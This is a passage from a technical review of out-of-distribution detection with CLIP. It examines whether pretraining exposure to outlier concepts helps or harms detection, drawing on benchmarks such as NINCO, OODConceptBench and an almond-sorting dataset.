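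NINCO comes closer to isolating the effect of exposure, because 55 of its 64 classes have some counterpart among ImageNet-21k's labels and nine do not. If pretraining on ImageNet-21k helps by teaching networks about the outliers, it should help more with the 55 classes that have one. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the two groups in how much pretraining helped, but they warned that the groups differ in size and difficulty.

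Comparing two versions of the same network partly removes the problem of difficulty. Six of their networks have one version trained only on ImageNet-1k and another pretrained on ImageNet-21k first. Two CLIP encoders also have two versions, both fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, one of them after extra training on ImageNet-12K, a labelled subset of ImageNet-21k. The table gives the average fall in FPR95, in percentage points, with the extra labelled training.

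| Extra training | Score | 9 classes without a counterpart | 55 classes with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (six networks) | Softmax | 7.5 | 14.2 |
| ImageNet-21k (six networks) | Mahalanobis | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| ImageNet-12K after CLIP (two networks) | Softmax | 11.0 | 14.3 |
| ImageNet-12K after CLIP (two networks) | Mahalanobis | 11.7 | −3.0 |

With the softmax score, the ImageNet-21k networks gained about twice as much on the outliers whose labels they had probably learned as on the other outliers, and all six gained more on that group. With the Mahalanobis score, five of the six gained less on those outliers. The extra ImageNet-12K training even made both CLIP networks slightly worse on them.

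It makes sense that labelled exposure helps the softmax score, since a network once trained to tell fur seals from sea lions may be less confident in calling a fur seal a sea lion. The Mahalanobis pattern is harder to explain. Perhaps unfamiliar objects produce unusual features that this score easily flags, and familiar ones don't, but nobody has tested that. Nine classes is also a very small sample, and ImageNet-12K may lack some of the 55.

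Extra fine-tuning on ImageNet-12K helps CLIP detect outliers, as *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also reports. Exposure to those outliers can't explain the whole gain, because both CLIP networks improved by 10 to 12 points, with either score, on the nine classes without a counterpart.

Zero-shot CLIP did worse on the 55 classes than on the other nine. With MCM, CLIP-B/16 accepted 82.6% of outliers from the 55 classes and 62.8% of those from the nine, a difference of 20 points. For CLIP-L/14 the difference was 13 points. For twelve networks trained only on ImageNet-1k and scored with the MCM formula on class averages, the difference in that direction never exceeded 9 points. If CLIP is more familiar with the 55 classes, as seems likely for subjects such as donuts, that familiarity hasn't made them easy to reject. The nine may be easier for CLIP for other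 reasons.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* describes fine-tuning CLIP with 15 million Flickr images from its pretraining data as examples of outliers. The paper found no clear correlation between detection performance and the distance of the ID dataset from the Flickr images. It suggests that pushing familiar images away from the ID classes damages what CLIP learned in pretraining. The experiment varied how close the ID images were to the Flickr collection, so it provides little evidence about exposure to the outliers.

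### Giving CLIP the outliers' names

Exposure becomes much more useful when the detector also has the names of the outlier classes. Fort and colleagues showed this with a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. They applied a softmax over the names of the task's classes and the outlier classes, then added up the probabilities of the task's names. (NegLabel later used the same kind of score with guessed outlier names.) As a control, they replaced the outliers' names with the task's own names preceded by "the opposite of". The table gives AUROC.

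| Task | Outliers | Task names only | With outlier names | With "the opposite of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 94.68 | 61.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 94.68 | 71.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 93.05 | 99.67 | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 96.90 | 99.95 | not given |

The two results of 94.68% are really one result. Swapping the task and the outliers turns a score of p into 1 − p and reverses which images should score higher, so the AUROC can't change. (The paper's introduction gives it as 94.8%.)

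The control shows that extra text helps only if it matches the outliers. CLIP must also have learned during pretraining to connect the words with the right kind of picture. Given an image of a ship, CLIP assigns most of the probability to the word "ship" instead of the task's class names. If it had never learned what a ship looks like, it would assign the word little probability. The name need not be specific, since the single word "number" was enough for house numbers.

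The first row also shows that exposure may help little without the names of the out-of-distribution classes. CIFAR-10's classes include cats, dogs, ships and trucks, which must be among the most common subjects on the web. CLIP had surely seen huge numbers of them, yet it reached just 69.49% with only CIFAR-100's names. Blurred images and closely related classes, such as trucks and pickup trucks, make this test difficult, but familiarity alone was clearly not enough.

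Example images of outliers can serve the same purpose as their names. Fort and colleagues took a frozen vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k's labels and trained a linear classifier on its features, using CIFAR-100's training images plus some labelled images of each outlier class in CIFAR-10. One image per outlier class gave an AUROC of 88.73%, ten gave 95.73% and a hundred gave 97.70%. When they first fine-tuned the transformer on CIFAR-100, one image per outlier class gave 98.70%. The pretrained features evidently made the outliers easy to separate once a classifier had been trained on examples of them.

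MCM has no such hint. It compares the image only with the task's class names, so it cannot use the link between pictures of wolves and the word "wolf". Exposure can affect MCM only by changing where the image encoder places pictures of wolves relative to those class names.

Earlier exposure could help or harm detection. CLIP's training pushes a picture of a wolf away from the other captions in the same batch, including any about huskies, and over many batches this should make wolf pictures less similar to "husky". But captions for wolves and huskies also share words such as "snow" and "pack", which could bring the two closer together. The earlier concept-frequency results don't show whether exposure helps or harms detection, because they measure only how well CLIP names an image.

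### Removing images from the training data

The cleanest way to test the effect of earlier exposure is to remove images from the training data, retrain the model and see what changes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for classification, to find out whether CLIP classifies drawings and other unusual pictures of ImageNet's classes well only because LAION contains similar pictures.

They began with 200 million deduplicated LAION pairs and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining data was no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. For the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, they deleted 8.3 million images.

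They then trained CLIP from scratch on the reduced data. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.21% to 44.78%. The new model scored 68.34% on ordinary ImageNet images. A network trained on ImageNet with that accuracy would be expected to classify only about 14% of the drawings correctly. The new model did about 30 points better, so close matches to the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. Accuracy on the drawings was similar, at 44.12%, when they deleted the close matches to six test sets at once, about 12.4 million images.

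However, deleting the closest matches left many other drawings in the data. If the test set contained a drawing of a dog, the procedure would delete similar drawings of dogs but could leave drawings of cats, cartoons of dogs and tattoos. The researchers acknowledged this and said that removing a whole style would need a reliable classifier for it.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) built a dataset of 57 million natural photographs. The researchers hand-labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 images from common test sets as natural photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on part of these labels to select the photographs, setting the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted as natural really were. They also used the classifiers to find that at least 6.4% of the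 data left over from the earlier experiment consisted of renditions.

The table compares CLIP models trained on different sets of 57 million images. It gives their average accuracy on test sets from which the researchers had removed pictures of the wrong type.

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random LAION images | 36.99 | 39.58 |
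| Natural photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |

CLIP classified fewer than half as many renditions correctly when its training data contained none. The ratio between the first two models was about the same for datasets of 4 million images as for 57 million. CLIP can do without the nearest matches to the test images, as the earlier experiment showed, but it loses most of its advantage on renditions when it has seen hardly any pictures in that style. A test of exposure to wolves would therefore need to remove all the wolves, because removing only those that resemble the test photographs could make exposure look unimportant.

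Both experiments measured how often CLIP correctly labeled unusual pictures of the task's own classes, so they don't show whether exposure helps outlier detection. When training data lacks drawings of dogs, CLIP gets worse at labeling a drawn dog as a dog. When it lacks wolves, CLIP will presumably get worse at labeling a wolf as a wolf. But for a detector for cat and dog breeds to work, wolves only have to match the breed names poorly, and removing wolves from the training data could make that more or less likely.

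No one appears to have published an experiment that removes outlier concepts from the pretraining data, retrains the model and measures detection. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists detecting PT-OOD images as a separate, novel task and describes the work on linear probes.

The 2024 removal experiment suggests a way to exclude wolves from the training data without finding every wolf among hundreds of millions of images, which would be very hard. The researchers kept only images that their classifier confidently accepted as natural and set aside the doubtful ones, which were more than 60% of the data. A similar filter could keep only pairs that almost certainly have no wolf in the picture or the caption. The comparison would be a second CLIP model trained on the same number of pairs, chosen just as strictly but with the wolves left in.

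If MCM then accepted wolves as in-distribution more often with the model that had never seen them, exposure would have been helping detection. A lower rate would mean it was harming detection. Testing the same two models using NegLabel, with "wolf" among its negative labels, would show how much exposure matters when the detector has a label for the outlier.

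## Whether the outliers are new to CLIP

Some researchers consider it irrelevant that CLIP was almost certainly trained on images of wolves, as long as it flags a wolf as outside a pet classifier's categories. Others want a detector for things nobody anticipated, and for them a test made of common web subjects overstates what CLIP can do.

### Two views of novelty

Ming and colleagues build the first view into their definition of an outlier. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) gives a good reason for it. Even a model trained on most of the web has to choose from a finite list of names, so anything missing from the list is unknown to the system, however well the model learned it in pretraining.

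They tested this with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. CLIP classified each image twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the image's own class name removed. A good detector should accept the correct answers from the first round and reject everything in the second. With the softmax score, the AUROC was 79.7%. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% of the accepted answers were correct, which implies that about 69% of the images with a missing name still passed. CLIP had classified 62% of the images correctly when their names were on the list, so at least three in ten were images that it could name in the first round but failed to reject in the second. Adding more names to the list made both classification and rejection worse.

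Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) argue in *ICONIC-444* that a strict test needs outliers that are entirely absent from the pretraining data, because familiar ones can inflate the results. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about tests of how well models classify distorted images. Older tests use distortions such as blur and JPEG artefacts, which are common on the web, so a model may do well only because its training data included them.

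The two sides would agree that the wolf is an outlier for the pet classifier, but they disagree about which outliers a test should contain. Someone can define outliers by the task and still object that plants, landscapes and textures are a poor sample of what a detector will encounter.

Supporters of the first view sometimes make claims that only the second kind of test could support. Ming and colleagues recommend MCM for situations where the unknowns can't be anticipated, but CLIP had probably seen many examples of the subjects they tested. Miyai and colleagues begin their survey with a self-driving car that must hand over control when it meets objects "not seen during training", but they then define outliers for CLIP without reference to its training.

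MCM doesn't directly measure either kind of novelty. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty shows only that no label clearly fits best, not that the image comes from a different distribution. MCM has a similar problem because it measures how much better the image matches one class name than the others.

The first view fits an app that sorts pet photographs, or a shop that files pictures of its products. Most wrong uploads will show ordinary things, and CLIP's training data covered most of those, so a test using such images predicts the app's performance fairly well. The second view fits systems that encounter things rarely photographed for the web, or things that didn't exist when CLIP was trained. Krumpl and colleagues give the example of a food-sorting machine that must remove foreign objects from a stream of almonds. Driving needs both kinds of test, because a car may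 encounter a familiar outlier such as a deer, or crash debris that may look like nothing in the training data.

### Satellite images and textures

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested CLIP on two tasks outside what they call its "comfort zone". For the first, they split the 38 kinds of place in PatternNet's satellite images into 19 classes and 19 near outliers. For the second, they split 47 kinds of texture into 23 classes and 24 near outliers. The table compares CLIP-B/16 with a ResNet-18 that they fine-tuned on each task. All detectors use the softmax score, and the figures are percentages.

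| Task | Measure | ResNet-18 | Linear probe on CLIP | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Classification accuracy | 99.78 | 99.59 | 70.12 |
| Satellite images | AUROC, near outliers | 94.91 | 96.32 | 72.50 |
| Textures | Classification accuracy | 79.46 | 83.70 | 55.76 |
| Textures | AUROC, near outliers | 71.53 | 80.74 | 59.63 |

Zero-shot CLIP trails the ResNet-18 by 22 points on satellite images and 12 on textures. But the linear probe beats the ResNet-18 on both, so CLIP's image encoder represents these images well enough for a classifier trained on labelled examples to separate the outliers. Zero-shot CLIP does badly because it can't match the images to the right names.

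Some of the difficulty comes from the class names. "Parking lot" is one of the task's classes and "parking space" is an outlier. Among the textures, "polka-dotted" and "striped" belong to the task, while "dotted" and "lined" are outliers. A detector given only the names has little basis for rejecting a picture of lines when "striped" is one of the classes. The ResNet-18 and the probe can learn the boundaries of the dataset's classes from the training images.

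NegLabel's extra names didn't solve this problem. The table gives AUROC for near outliers, then for far ones. The far outliers come from six other datasets, whose images include small everyday photographs, scenes and digits.

| Task | CLIP model | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | ViT-B/32 | 66.26 / 84.82 | 57.81 / 97.16 |
| Satellite images | ViT-B/16 | 71.85 / 86.81 | 65.85 / 98.49 |
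| Satellite images | ViT-L/14 | 81.29 / 94.50 | 74.15 / 98.80 |
| Textures | ViT-B/32 | 63.19 / 91.57 | 52.09 / 89.78 |
| Textures | ViT-B/16 | 61.84 / 86.91 | 55.03 / 90.67 |
| Textures | ViT-L/14 | 65.87 / 92.78 | 63.69 / 91.67 |

(MCM's near-outlier results for ViT-B/16 differ slightly from those in the previous table because the temperature is different.)

The extra names made detection of near outliers worse in all six cases, by 2 to 11 points, although they had helped the same models on ImageNet. They helped a lot with far outliers on the satellite task. This pattern makes sense because NegLabel picks words unlike the task's classes. The list may well include a word that fits a photograph of a frog, but is less likely to include "parking space". Some satellite images of the task's own classes may also match an unrelated word by accident, which would lower their scores.

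These experiments don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar outliers, because the ID classes are unfamiliar too. CLIP classified 70% of the satellite images correctly with only 19 names to choose from, compared with 67% on ImageNet with 1,000. Weaker recognition of the ID classes would lower the AUROC whatever the outliers are. The outliers' unfamiliarity is also debatable. They include swimming pools and tennis courts, which are common subjects, although web photographs usually show them from the ground.

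### Almonds on a sorting machine

Krumpl and colleagues used images that are less like those on the web. Their 3.1 million images show small objects falling past an industrial camera against a blue background. One task has seven almond-related classes, including almond shells. The near outliers are other foods and the far outliers are non-food objects such as glass and stones, all photographed by the same machine. Two other groups of outliers are pictures from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as camera failures.

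MCM on CLIP-B/16 did worse than chance on all four groups. For example, it usually gave a higher score to a photograph of a landscape than to one of an almond. Its AUROC was 43.7% on other foods, 37.5% on non-food objects, 22.9% on the ordinary pictures and 9.6% on the synthetic images.

Unfamiliar outliers can't be the reason CLIP failed in Krumpl and colleagues' tests, because it did worse when the outliers were ordinary photographs than when they were objects from the sorting machine. They conclude that CLIP fails on data outside its training distribution, which is a fair description of the almonds. CLIP classified the almonds with 20% accuracy, against about 14% for guessing among seven classes, and improving the prompts raised its accuracy only to 35%.

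The scoring rule probably explains this. An almond probably matches all seven almond names about equally well, so MCM gives it a low score. A landscape matches all seven badly, but it gets a higher score if it matches one slightly better than the rest. Scoring by the largest cosine would avoid this problem, and it did beat MCM on cat and dog breeds, which also have closely related names. Krumpl and colleagues don't report it for the almonds.

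Their experiments with vision-only networks provide better evidence about familiar outliers. They trained one small ConvNeXt on the almond task from scratch and fine-tuned another that was pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC without and with pretraining.

| Outliers | Softmax score | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 73.1 / 87.7 | 83.8 / 90.6 |
| Non-food objects | 74.6 / 89.4 | 88.3 / 92.9 |
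| Ordinary pictures, some from ImageNet | 57.5 / 93.9 | 91.8 / 97.4 |
| Synthetic images | 61.1 / 93.9 | 89.1 / 96.4 |

Most of the benefit of pretraining seems to come from better features in general. Krumpl and colleagues attribute part of the gain on ordinary pictures to exposure, since some of those pictures come from ImageNet's test set. With the softmax score, pretraining helped most on ordinary pictures, by 36 points. But it helped almost as much on the synthetic images, by 33 points, even though ImageNet contains no simulated camera failures. With nearest neighbours, the gains were between 5 and 7 points on all four groups.

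A detector trained for the task can also miss foreign objects. With a ResNet-18 trained on the almond images, Krumpl and colleagues' best method still accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts at the usual threshold, which rejects 5% of good almonds. They consider that too wasteful for real sorting and recommend testing at 1%, where even more foreign objects would pass.

### OODConceptBench

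Luo and colleagues tried to find out directly which concepts CLIP-like models don't know. Their October 2026 benchmark, OODConceptBench, covers 560 short phrases in seven categories, including concepts affected by the passage of time, fictional things, fine-grained textures, and images whose written words conflict with the picture.

The benchmark began with 47,747 images from web search and image generators. Filtering with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 removed images that looked too similar to ImageNet's classes or to a set of rarer classes, leaving 30,752 in the full benchmark. A harder subset contains the 14,285 images that the same model matched poorly to their assigned phrases.

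Similarities from different models aren't directly comparable, so each model gets its own threshold:

1. Take 2,000 ordinary images, 500 each from sets of handwritten digits, small everyday pictures (two sets) and pets.
2. For each image, compute its similarity to the 553 phrases that remain in the benchmark, and keep the largest.
3. Set the threshold at the 1,901st smallest of these 2,000 values, so that about 5% of ordinary images exceed it by accident.

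A model recognises a benchmark image if the image's similarity to its own phrase is above the threshold. Otherwise, Luo and colleagues call the concept OOD for that model. They tested 37 models, which recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of the full benchmark and between 0.5% and 59.6% of the harder subset. Both minimums come from the same weak model. Without that model and its next-larger relative, which recognised 25.1%, the range on the full benchmark is 53.0% to 79.8%. OpenAI's CLIP-B/16 recognised 66.8% of the full benchmark and 37.4% of the harder subset.

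On average, the models recognised only 42.9% of the time-lagged images, the lowest of any category, and 30.9% of those in the harder subset. They did best on fictional concepts, recognising 84.1% of the images and 68.9% of those in the harder subset. Fictional concepts should have been among the hardest if a model could recognise only what it had seen. Perhaps CLIP can recognise new combinations of familiar parts, or perhaps the web already contains plenty of fantasy art.

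The source of the images could also explain the difference. An image generator produces what the phrase describes, while a web search may return something only loosely related. In categories with both kinds of image, the generated ones matched their phrases better on average. Each of these two categories has images from a single source, and the fictional ones presumably came from a generator.

Models released in 2025 recognised 54.2% of the time-lagged images in the full benchmark, up from 30.4% for those released in 2021. Recognition of fictional concepts rose almost as much, by 20 points, which suggests that newer training data doesn't fully explain the increase. All the 2021 models are versions of OpenAI's CLIP and all the 2025 ones are versions of SigLIP2, so they differ in much more than the date of their data.

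Using CLIP to select the images causes several problems. The first two filters remove images that CLIP finds similar to common categories, which are the outliers a CLIP detector would be likely to accept. The third filter picks images that match their phrases badly, which favours search results that don't show the concept at all. Luo and colleagues deliberately left ordinary search errors in at the start and relied on the filters to deal with them. The third filter is also unfair to the CLIP model that does the filtering. It keeps only images with a similarity below 0.3031, and that model's recognition threshold is 0.2949, so the model can recognise an image in the harder subset only if its similarity falls between the two. The model's score dropped from 60.5% to 15.0%.

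The benchmark's main limitation for outlier detection is that, like the concept-frequency results, it measures recognition rather than rejection. A pet classifier could correctly reject an object that CLIP doesn't recognise, or wrongly accept one that it does.

In a supplementary test of rejection, with pet photographs as the ID images, the AUROC was 83.0% on the full benchmark and 83.1% on the harder subset. The harder images were therefore no harder to reject, although every model recognised fewer of them. This suggests that a model's ability to reject outliers doesn't have to depend on its ability to recognise them, as one would expect if rejection doesn't use the outlier's name.

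However, the test may not have used an ordinary zero-shot detector. The average confidence on the benchmark images was 0.263 whether the ID images were pets, CIFAR-100 or STL-10. That average should have changed with the task if the detector had used each task's own class names. The score probably came from one fixed list of names, which would also help explain the low AUROC of 39.5% with CIFAR-100 as the task.

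### Common objects that models miss

Lin and colleagues argue in OODBench (February 2026) that nobody can verify that a category is new to a web-trained model, because nobody can list everything the model has learned. They instead define OOD by the individual object, which need not belong to a new category. A common object in a picture counts as OOD if it has little to do with the picture's main subject or has an unusual form.

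To find such objects, they scored labelled street scenes and everyday photographs with CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2. They flagged an object if its score was low or if a wrong category scored higher. The benchmark has about 40,000 image-category pairs, including 18,000 hard cases that both models flagged. The researchers then asked larger vision-language models, such as GPT-4o, whether each image contained the object. Most models were 20 to 30 points less accurate on the hard cases than on ordinary ones.

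The same photograph can be an outlier under one of the three definitions but not another. For the pet classifier, a clear photograph of a wolf is an outlier under the task-relative definition. Luo and colleagues would count it as OOD only for a model that failed to match it to "wolf". Lin and colleagues probably wouldn't count it, but they might count a photograph of a husky half hidden behind a parked car, even though the pet classifier should accept it. Their results matter for driving, where missing a pedestrian is dangerous. But a low score on OODBench shows that a model overlooks known objects, which is a different failure from accepting unknown ones.

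### Four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar

The table sorts the experiments by whether the ID classes and the outliers are familiar to CLIP. Nobody has counted most of these concepts in the training data, so the table uses CLIP's accuracy on the ID classes and the type of image as rough guides. The first row comes from Ming and colleagues, who tested MCM with the names of pet breeds.

| ID classes | Outliers | Experiment | AUROC |
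|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Pet breeds against plants, scenes and textures | 99.6 |
| Familiar | Familiar | ImageNet images against the same images with their class names removed | 79.7 |
| Familiar | Partly unfamiliar | Pets against OODConceptBench | 83.0 |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | Almonds against ordinary pictures | 22.9 |
| Unfamiliar | Mostly familiar | Satellite images against six other datasets | 86.8 |
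| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Almonds against other foods on the same machine | 43.7 |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Satellite images against other kinds of place | 71.9 |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Textures against other textures | 61.8 |

CLIP isn't consistently better at detecting familiar outliers. With almonds as the task, it did worse on familiar outliers than on unfamiliar ones. With satellite images it did better on familiar outliers, but those outliers looked much less like the task's images. The two results for familiar classes and familiar outliers differ by 20 points, which shows how much detection depends on how closely the outliers resemble the classes.

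Only one test combines familiar classes with unfamiliar outliers, although this combination would best show whether CLIP can reject what nobody anticipated. That test uses a doubtful score, and most CLIP-like models recognised more than half of its supposedly unfamiliar images. A few outliers in the standard test sets, such as NINCO's long-tailed silverfish, may also be unfamiliar to CLIP, but an average over the whole set doesn't show how well CLIP rejects them.

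The time-lagged images in OODConceptBench could help fill the gap. Someone would first have to remove the search errors and check which objects appeared after a model's training data was collected. Running MCM with ImageNet's class names on the remaining images, and on images of older objects of the same kinds, would then show whether CLIP is worse at rejecting new objects.
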